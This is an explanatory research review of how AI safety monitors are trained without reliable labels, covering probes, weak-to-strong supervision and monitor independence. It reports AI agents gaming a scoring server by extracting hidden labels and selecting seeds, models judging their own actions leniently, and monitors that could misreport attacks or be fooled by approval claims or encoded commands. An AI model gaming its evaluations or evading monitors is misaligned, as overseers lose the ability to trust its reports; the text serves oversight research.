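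Burns, who helped develop CCS, had suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns's suggestion seems more promising for monitoring than for knowledge in general, because a few staged attacks could rule out many candidate features. This would require labels, but far fewer than ordinary training.

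### What the confidence term selects

Schouten and Bloem found that CCS favors prominent features because of its confidence term. The term is supposed to prevent a probe from giving 0.5 to everything. They prevented this instead by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and removing directions in which the training data did not vary. If the confidence term had no other function, CCS should have worked without it. But with both changes, accuracy without the term was only 58–74% on five datasets where ordinary CCS was 87–100% accurate.

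A linear probe gives a confident score when an activation lies far along the probe's direction. For a probe of fixed length, average confidence is therefore highest in directions along which the activations vary a lot. As a result, the confidence term pulls the probe towards whatever makes the largest difference to the activations, which improves the probe if that is truth and makes it worse otherwise.

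Results on COPA, a dataset about common-sense causes, show how this can go wrong even when nobody has planted a distraction. The task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. Schouten and Bloem looked for the direction in the model's activations along which the two versions of each item differed most, relative to how much the activations varied along it anyway. The strongest direction separated unpleasant from pleasant events. The second strongest predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, so the model did represent the answer, but less prominently than sentiment.

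Their method can also warn, without labels, that a probe may be unreliable. If the data isolate one feature, one direction should be stronger than the rest. CCS was less reliable on datasets where several directions were about equally strong. A developer could run this check on a monitor's activations before trusting a probe. But one dominant direction shows only that the data contain one dominant contrast, so someone still has to check whether that contrast is harm.

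### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues asked whether these problems also affect newer methods and more realistic data. They tested three conditions that a monitor's developer is likely to meet:

| Condition | Data | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| A distracting feature | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), each with a correct and an incorrect solution | A professor's endorsement, extra punctuation or a different tense, attached to one solution at random |
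| A distracting feature | Political statements (LIAR) | Whether the prompt asked about factual correctness or political leaning |
| A distracting feature | Comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | Whether the prompt asked about toxicity or another feature, such as sexual explicitness |
| Unbalanced training data | GSM8K solutions | The share of correct solutions, from 0% to 100% |
| Unbalanced training data | Shell commands from the Ctrl-Z experiment | The share of safe sequences: 50%, 99% or 100% |
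| Questions without an objective answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political opinions | Whether a claim could be right or wrong at all |

They asked Llama 3.1 directly, used bootstrapped prompts, and trained probes with CCS and PCA. They trained another probe only on labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger, hoping it would generalise to harder questions. They used prompts and probes with true labels for the task itself as ceilings.

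The set-up slightly favoured the unsupervised probes. CCS and PCA don't show which end of their scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever gave the higher AUROC. They also took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K. Both choices used labels that a developer might not have.

The professor's endorsement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends on how salient the feature is to the model. The equivalent for a monitor might be an agent's claim, in a code comment, that the security team has approved the command.

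On the political statements, every method tracked political leaning when the prompt specified it. When the prompt specified factual correctness instead, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still tracked political leaning better than factual correctness. On the news comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt specified sexual explicitness. Describing the desired concept in the prompt is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the methods that worked on one dataset failed on the other.

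Toxicity was the salient feature in the news comments, so a monitor meant to detect toxic text might learn the right concept through self-training, without labels. Confidence may be a good signal of harm that is obvious in the wording but a poor signal of harm that depends on what a command does.

### When almost every training example is safe

CCS may work poorly on unbalanced data because its normalisation step subtracts the average activation separately for "Yes" and "No" answers. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction, with +1 for true and −1 for false. If every session in the training set is safe, the answer "Yes, this is suspicious" is always false, so its average is −1. Subtracting that average leaves zero for every session, which removes the information the probe needs.

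If 1% of the sessions are malicious, the average is −0.98. The variance along the truth direction is then about 0.04, compared with 1 in a balanced set. Truth accounts for so little of the variation that another feature can easily dominate.

The results on GSM8K only partly fit this. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data. The researchers call this surprising, and the normalisation argument can't explain it.

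The shell commands were harder. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This probe had never trained on a shell command, so it can't have learned to recognise the backup model's style. But with the 8-billion-parameter Llama it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced data.

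The unsupervised methods were already weak on balanced shell data, so imbalance is not the only cause. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this weakness to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe tracking length would indeed score close to 0.5.

### Confident answers to undecidable questions

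Some sessions have no clear label, because the operator's policy doesn't cover them or experts disagree about what it means. A good monitor would give these intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues tested for this by mixing mathematical solutions with political opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

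where G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for those on the political opinions, Var for variance and μ for the average. If a method spreads its mathematical scores widely, with a variance of 4, and keeps its political scores near the same average, with a variance of 0.25, the result is 2/2.125, or 94%. If the two sets of scores have identical distributions, it is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping ended up labelling all the liberal opinions as correct. A probe trained on true labels, with a target of 0.5 for every opinion, did much better. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and CCS probably failed because the two halves differ so much. But the bootstrapping result is worrying for monitors, because the method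 gave consistent, confident labels to matters of opinion.

High confidence is also a poor sign of correctness on questions that have answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, with probes trained on correctness. Only the probes trained on correctness could separate wrong answers from right ones. Models often repeat common misconceptions consistently across samples, which makes entropy low even though the answers are wrong. A monitor could be just as confident in a common misconception about which commands are safe.

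### Ensembles and combined methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient feature was the wrong one, the right one would be among the next few. So they combined 128 or 256 probes, either all random or all from PCA, and weighted them in two ways. The first method adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current group on at least half of the training items. This needs no labels, but it strengthens whatever most of the probes already track.

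The second weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy number comparisons. The weights are proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. A separate method trains a single probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard data and true labels for the easy data. Both use unlabelled data to find candidate concepts and easy labels to exclude the wrong ones.

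These methods sometimes helped, as the PCA combinations did on the political statements, but none did well in all three conditions. Cluster normalisation, which is designed to deal with distracting features, did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's endorsement. Adjusting all the probes to have equal variance made the combinations worse.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test some of the best candidates. They did no fine-tuning, tried no weak-to-strong methods, and had their models answer without reasoning first. So their results don't cover Martin and Roger's monitors, which trained on verdicts reached after reasoning. Reasoning might help a model disregard a professor's endorsement, but it could also give the model a justification for following it.

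### Learning from easy examples

The strong result on shell commands came from easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on examples that people can label reliably and using it on ones they can't. For monitoring, the easy examples might be undisguised attacks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) argues for this approach. It compares how much easy and hard training data improve a model's accuracy on hard questions. If hard data raise accuracy from 60% to 70% and easy data raise it to 68%, easy data provide 80% of the improvement. In the study's experiments, this share was 70–100%. Easy data could even beat hard data when the hard labels contained more errors or cost more to collect. The proposed explanation is that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty.

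Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They rated questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. Their rating model gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − β)],

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. A model one unit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model one unit below gets it right 27% of the time. The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. As the distance grew, the benefit shrank, and some models ended up worse than before training.

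The two studies may partly disagree because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, had little relation to what models found difficult. An "easy" set chosen by people may therefore contain many questions that are hard for a model, which would make generalisation look better than it is. Kordi and colleagues also report gains over an untrained model in points, not as a share of the gain from training on hard data. If training on hard data would have added only two points, a gain of 1.5 points would look negligible in their results, even though it is 75% of that gain.

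The ability to judge answers may transfer between easy and hard problems better than the ability to write them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a mathematics model got worse at writing solutions when it moved from easy to hard problems, or from hard to easy. Kordi and colleagues describe the same study as finding that reward models can generalise to harder problems. Monitors are closer to reward models because they also judge, which fits the 0.87 on shell commands, but the result with the smaller Llama shows that a developer can't assume the transfer will happen. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that training on easy data works less well when the hard data are very different.

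A developer can improve the odds by including attacks at several levels of difficulty, ranked by how often existing monitors miss them, because the attacks that are hard for a model to catch may not be the ones that look hard to a security expert.

### Pseudo-labels when harm is rare

A hypothetical example shows how these problems enter a training set. A developer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. A first monitor catches 60% of the harmful ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It therefore applies the label "harmful" to 60 harmful transcripts and 495 harmless ones, so only 60 of those 555 labels, about 11%, are right. It labels the other 40 harmful transcripts "safe".

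Almost 95% of all the labels are correct, which sounds good until one notices that labelling everything "safe" would be 99% correct.

Now suppose the developer keeps only the monitor's most confident labels, and that this removes nearly all the false alarms. The figures for the second row are assumptions, chosen to show a threshold working fairly well:

| Labels kept | "Harmful", correctly | "Harmful", wrongly | "Safe", correctly | "Safe", wrongly | Harmful transcripts left out |
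|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 495 | 9,405 | 40 | 0 |
| Most confident only | 30 | 10 | 7,920 | 15 | 55 |

The threshold undoes most of the damage from false alarms, so three-quarters of the "harmful" labels are now correct. It also removes 25 of the 40 missed attacks, because the monitor was unsure about them.

The confidence threshold can't remove the 15 attacks that the monitor confidently labels "safe". They make up only 0.2% of the "safe" labels, but they are a third of the 45 harmful transcripts still in the training set. If they share a disguise, the monitor's errors on them will be consistent, and training will reinforce those errors. The threshold has also left out 55 harmful transcripts, including many that would have been the most useful for training. The remaining harmful transcripts are obvious attacks labelled "harmful" and disguised ones labelled "safe".

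Raising the threshold further could make things worse if the monitor's confidence tracks something other than harm. A monitor that treats claims of official approval as evidence of safety would be most confident in the "safe" labels it gives to sessions containing them, so attacks that use this trick would make up a larger share of the labels that pass a stricter threshold. The developer also needs transcripts with trusted labels to know that a threshold has reduced false alarms from 495 to 10.

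### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate unsupervised method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. Developers most want these methods where they have no reliable labels, and without such labels they can't measure accuracy. A good result on GSM8K is only weak evidence that a method is adequate, because GSM8K lacks the conditions that cause the failures.

The measurements a developer can make without labels may all improve while the monitor gets worse. Suppose the monitor in the example learns to call everything safe. Its entropy falls, its verdicts agree perfectly, and its flag rate drops from 5.55% to zero. An operator tired of false alarms could mistake this for success.

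Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest one check that needs no labels for harm. A developer can add a claim of approval to a random half of the sessions and compare the monitor's scores with and without it. If the claim changes many verdicts, the monitor's scores depend on something that should not affect them. This check takes little work, but it tests only the distractions the developer thinks of, and a monitor that ignores them all may still miss attacks.

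### How many trusted examples a check needs

A small set of trusted examples can detect the worst failures. If a monitor's true false positive rate is r, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent harmless cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result on 300 cases therefore bounds the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For other rates, the number of cases required is roughly 3/r, and it rises by more than half if the monitor raises a single false alarm:

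| Upper bound on the false positive rate | Harmless cases needed with no false alarms | With one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,490 |

These numbers are manageable because harmless sessions are plentiful, although someone still has to confirm they are harmless. Measuring missed attacks is harder. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Finding 100 harmful cases by random sampling would take about 10,000 labels even if 1% of sessions were harmful.

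Auditing the "safe" labels has the same difficulty. In the example, 40 of the 9,445 transcripts labelled "safe" are harmful, but a random sample of 300 would contain none of them more than a quarter of the time. Such a sample would show only that at most about 1% of the "safe" transcripts are harmful, which could still mean 94 attacks, more than the 60 the monitor caught.

Staged attacks are an easy source of harmful cases, but the detection rate then applies only to the kinds of attack that were staged. The cases also need to be independent. Three hundred sessions that repeat ten tasks give much less information than three hundred different tasks. Test tasks should not appear in training either, so Canavan and colleagues kept the tasks in their shell-command test set separate from those in the training set.

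The developer should also keep the final test set out of every earlier decision. If 20 monitors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce no false alarms on 300 harmless cases. A developer who picks that monitor and reports its clean result has learned very little about its false positive rate, and needs to test it on 300 new cases.

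## Do weak-to-strong results carry over to overseeing more capable systems?

A developer can check a monitor against trusted labels only where someone can judge the sessions correctly. If a system is more capable than any available judge, its hardest sessions will have no such labels. The developer must then rely on weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model takes the place of people and supervises a larger one. These experiments reproduce the central difficulty of learning from a weaker supervisor, and researchers can score the result because they have the true labels. The findings carry over only if people's mistakes affect a very capable student in much the same way that a small model's mistakes affect a larger one.

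### What the original experiments left out

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* names two differences between its experiments and the real problem, either of which could make the results too optimistic. The first is that human errors may be easy for a future model to imitate. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one will be good at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes.

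If human reviewers approve any command with a reassuring comment next to it, a student trained on their labels could learn either to detect harm or to predict the reviewers' decisions. Predicting the decisions fits the labels better because it also reproduces their mistakes. Larger students tend to copy fewer errors than smaller ones, but with human supervisors they could therefore copy more.

The other difference is that the pretraining text may already demonstrate the tested skills. GPT-4's training text almost certainly includes questions much like those in SciQ, a science dataset used in the experiments, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the student had already learned from that text. A more capable system may acquire skills, for example through reinforcement learning, that no person has demonstrated in writing, and weak labels may be worse at bringing those out.

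*Trust Functions* shows how much a student can know before a weak teacher trains it. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before any training and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the usual formula for performance gap recovered (PGR), the student had closed 78% of the gap between those 52.6% and 87.0% scores before seeing any of the teacher's labels. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy to 86.0%.

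The same study also found a promising way to filter out the teacher's wrong labels. The researchers trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's activations, which of the teacher's labels were correct, and kept only those it rated most likely to be correct. The student then reached 87.1%, as good as with true labels. But the network had learned from true labels on a similar set of questions, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

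*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the concern about pretraining more directly. Qwen models, whose pretraining had prepared them well for mathematics and science, generalised from weak supervision in those subjects but failed on graph problems. Llama models failed in all three areas. A developer should therefore expect weak labels to work better for kinds of attack that are common in the monitor's pretraining text than for kinds that rarely appear there.

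### Bringing the experiment closer to the real case

Supporters can reply that researchers can reduce these differences one at a time. To address pretraining, the OpenAI team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a student built on DINO, a model that learns from images without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used the same pair of models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, where AlexNet was 54.9% accurate, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, a PGR of about 61%. So the effect doesn't require the student to have seen the answers in pretraining. But the experiment still tests an ordinary human skill, recognizing what is in a photograph.

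The OpenAI team studied imitation using artificial supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to copy. Students generalised better when the errors were hard to copy, which suggests that the main results depend on the kind of mistakes small models make. The auxiliary confidence loss could still help when the errors were easy to copy.

The team also proposed having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest models, so that the labels would contain real human mistakes but adults would still know the right answers. Another proposal was to test whether a weakly supervised reward model holds up when a second model trains to get high scores from it. This matters for monitors too, because an agent may learn to do whatever the monitor fails to flag, or a person may look for those gaps.

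Experiments like these can make the analogy much better, and the AlexNet result answers one objection, but they still need someone who knows the correct answers. At best, a developer could show that a method works across many gaps between supervisor and student, then hope that it also works across the next one.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced that AI agents had found a large improvement in weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. The student had to pick the better of two chat responses, or decide whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code was correct. All three tasks involve judging someone else's output,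 so they resemble monitoring more than most of the 2023 text tasks did.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident weak labels
- unsupervised elicitation, starting from the student's own untrained predictions
- training the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge

The best PGR they achieved on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each from a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, getting a PGR each time. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had reached 0.97.

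The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 is not a fair contest between people and agents. The people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. But 0.97 is a remarkable score for a task on which people had struggled, and the methods themselves are interesting:

| Method | What it does | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | Favours items where the weak label agrees with a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe, then rewards the student for confident, consistent answers | 0.93 |
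| Posterior labels | Estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and combines its label with the student's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on everything | 0.68 |

In the agents' first method, weak labels and self-training can make up for each other's faults. The weak labels determine which end of the CCS probe's scale means "true", and consistency then helps to identify which weak labels are wrong. The student must also reverse its preference when the two responses swap places. This is a useful check on comparisons, but it has no direct equivalent for a monitor that scores one session at a time.

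Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to the other tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code.

### Gaming the score

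The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others.

In another hack, agents extracted true labels from the server by changing their prediction for one test item, leaving the others alone, and checking whether the PGR went up. They did this for the five items they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the best result, which made the test set part of the training process. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the hacks, but none of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents kept finding new ones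 after each fix.

Even the legitimate progress depended on true labels, because the server needed them to calculate every PGR. A developer overseeing a system whose outputs no one can judge would not have those labels. The agents' approach could still work if a method they found on tasks with known answers transferred unchanged to tasks without known answers. The results for code show that such a transfer can succeed or do harm, and without true labels the developer would not know which had happened.

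The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat responses people found more helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical account reports a PGR of only 0.78 for the posterior-label method on the original chat task. The top-scoring method might have done better on Sonnet 4.

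Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because they asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token, and its preferences were too slight to correct the weak labels. Letting it reason first might help. One trial of one method isn't enough to show whether the approach works at scale, but the failure is a reason not to treat 0.97 as the likely result for a production monitor.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

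In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learns from the same kind of data it later labels. But human supervisors of advanced systems will often have to judge things unlike anything they have seen. Jeon and colleagues tested this with AlexNet and DINO by training the supervisor on one set of images and having it label another. On artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

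They also used three datasets in which the change occurs naturally. The table gives accuracy, and the "combined supervisors" column refers to their own method, RAVEN, with three weak models:

| Images the supervisor labelled | Supervisor | Student | Student with combined supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs (ImageNet) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
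| Medical images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

With ordinary training, PGR averaged only 1.8% on the three unfamiliar datasets, partly because the ceiling model learned from true labels for the new images, which made the gap much larger. But the student's gain over its supervisor also shrank, from 12 points on familiar photographs to between −0.5 and 3 points.

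RAVEN raised average PGR to 16.1%. It first trains the student on items where all the weak supervisors agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight as training continues. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without access to true labels. This is encouraging, but if every supervisor passes the same disguised attack, their agreement will make it one of the "easy" items that the student learns first.

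The results for preferences were better. In the test most relevant to safety, Jeon and colleagues trained a supervisor on comparisons of how helpful responses were, then had it label comparisons of how harmless responses were. PGR was 22%, against 23% when the supervisor had learned from harmlessness comparisons. However, the student of the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the loss.

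A change in the mix of cases can also cause problems, even if every case looks familiar. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied data in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. For example, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can rely on the background to tell them apart. This clue fails on minority groups such as cows in deserts.

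In a theoretical model of weak-to-strong training, a student given enough weak labels always beats its supervisor if the minority group (examples that break a misleading pattern) makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on its supervisor however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. For a monitor, the misleading clue might be encoded text, which is common in staged attacks and rare in ordinary work. If 5% of the supervisor's training sessions break this pattern and 30% of the sessions it labels do, the squared difference is 0.0625. If only 10% of the labelled sessions break it, the squared difference is 0.0025, or 25 times smaller.

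Liu and colleagues partly repaired the failures by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident. This worked consistently on several image datasets, with ten pairs of models, and required no information about which examples belonged to the minority. The method relies on the student's confidence tracking the right feature better than its supervisor's labels do, which may not be true for disguised attacks.

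### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

An average score can also hide where a student makes its mistakes. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was unsure, so the supervisor could not have warned anyone. They used Llama models and two datasets of paired responses labelled with human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

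They scored a model's confidence in the response people preferred as

C = σ(average log-probability per token of the preferred response − the same for the rejected one),

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the model agrees with people. In the main analysis, the student counted as confidently wrong if its score was below 0.25, and the supervisor as unsure if its score was between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the share of the student's errors that met both conditions:

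| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The differences are large, and the worst combination differed between the two datasets. On both, these errors made up a larger share with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning under the same type of supervisor. The figures are shares of errors, so they don't show how often each student was wrong overall. The experiments included no student trained on human labels, so they can't show that weak supervision caused the confident mistakes.

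Osooli and colleagues suggest monitoring the variance of the student's confidence scores, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors. Some of that relationship follows from the definitions. The standard deviation was about 0.30 in the setting with the highest variance but about 0.12 in the setting with the lowest, where few scores could therefore fall below 0.25. The researchers call the result exploratory because it comes from only eight settings. Measuring the variance requires human preference labels, since the score depends on which response people preferred. If a developer has a held-out set of these labels, a sudden increase in variance would be a sensible reason to check a monitor more closely.

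They also derive a limit on the student's squared error that holds without the special assumptions of Charikar and colleagues' theorem:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √disagreement)².

If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the student's error could be as high as (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, it would be at most 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The same disagreement is therefore possible whether the student has a smaller error than the supervisor or one more than twice as large.

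### Why an accurate supervisor may teach badly

It seems obvious that a developer with several weak supervisors should prefer the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be wrong. They study students that are linear in their training labels, such as a linear probe fitted to fixed activations. In the simplest case, a student can represent some patterns of error and not others. It inherits the patterns that it can represent and filters out the rest, so

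student's error = error it would have with true labels + inherited error.

Here are two made-up supervisors for a student that would be perfect with true labels:

| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisor's total error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Supervisor B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Supervisor B has less than half the error of Supervisor A, but its student has three times the error of A's student. In monitoring, Supervisor A might be a tired reviewer who makes many unrelated mistakes, and Supervisor B a careful one who always approves encoded commands. The student can't find a pattern in A's mistakes, but it can easily learn from B to approve encoded commands. In Li and Cai's own example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

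Unlabelled data can't always reveal whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the sessions, the supervisors' scores and the students' scores are identical, and only the true values differ. A student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other, but no analysis of agreement or confidence could tell the two worlds apart.

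A developer can use a few trusted labels to choose among supervisors. The number of unknown quantities to estimate is at most one less than the number of supervisors, so at most two for three supervisors, however complicated the student is. In practice, this means training a student on each supervisor's labels and using the trusted examples to compare the students, not the supervisors. The theory covers only linear students, so fine-tuning a whole language model may behave differently.

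In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, more accurate supervisors did produce more accurate students, which seems to contradict Li and Cai's warning. But most of these supervisors were copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Such copies probably make similar kinds of error, so the one with the least total error would usually pass on the least to its student. Li and Cai's warning applies when supervisors make different kinds of error, as a small model, a keyword rule and a human expert would.

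### Monitors built from the model they watch

If an agent runs on a developer's most capable model, the most capable monitor available may be a copy of that model. Such a monitor would be able to follow the agent's work, but would also make the same misjudgements.

Suppose a model mistakes 5% of dangerous commands for safe ones. As a monitor, it would catch about 95% of a varied set of staged attacks. Now suppose an agent using the same model is trying to avoid harm. It won't run the dangerous commands it recognises, so the harmful commands it does run come mostly from the 5% it misjudges. A monitor built on the same model would approve nearly all of those. The 95% catch rate on staged attacks therefore greatly overstates how well the monitor will catch the agent's own mistakes.

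Using another model for oversight helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a strong positive relationship between capability and similarity, after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

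A developer may therefore have to choose between a more capable monitor and a more independent one. These studies used general questions, so the correlation could be higher or lower for judgements about harm. The measure in *Correlated Errors* also wouldn't work for a monitor, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. A better measure is the share of attacks that both monitors miss. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% will get past both. If 6% get past both, the second monitor catches only 40% of the attacks that the first misses.

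Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested how ten frontier models rated the same action in different contexts. The models often rated it more favourably when it appeared as something they had just done, in the same turn or an earlier one, than when it was presented for review. The tests covered computer use, information leaks, and whether code was correct or harmful.

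The bias toward leniency was strongest for actions the model had itself just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other systems' transcripts will therefore underestimate the bias. Giving the monitor the log in a new conversation, as material to review, should remove much of the leniency. It won't correct errors the monitor shares with the model it oversees, because a model that misjudges a command as safe will do so in a new conversation too.

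### Honest mistakes and deliberate misreporting

In the cases so far, the monitor's verdict has reflected its own judgement, even when that judgement was wrong or biased. A monitor could also recognise an attack and report it as harmless. The OpenAI team calls a model honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly test whether training can bring out true beliefs in a student that has no reason to hide them.

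None of the results on inherited error shows a student deliberately misleading its supervisor. The measure that Osooli and colleagues call "blind-spot deception" records only a pattern of confidence, not an intention to mislead. The lenient ratings in *Self-Attribution Bias* could come from a habit of continuing consistently with earlier text rather than from a model covering for itself. The gaming in Anthropic's study came closest to deliberate evasion, but the agents running the experiments did it, not the students they trained.

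Weak labels may not work well against misreporting. Suppose a supervisor can correctly judge 80% of sessions and leaves the others unlabelled. A monitor that reports honestly on those 80% and calls every other session harmless would match every label, so training would not correct it. If the monitor could tell which sessions people were able to check, a high score on a trusted test would also be misleading. An honest student trained on the same labels might well generalise correctly to the remaining 20%, as students in the experiments often did.

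Researchers could test this by training a model to let one kind of attack through and questioning it in another setting to confirm that it still recognises that attack. They could then train it on weak labels for other kinds of attack and measure whether it starts to report the first kind. If it did, weak supervision would have overcome at least a misreporting habit that researchers had trained into the model. Misreporting that developed without deliberate training might be harder to correct, and researchers would not know in advance which attacks to ask about.
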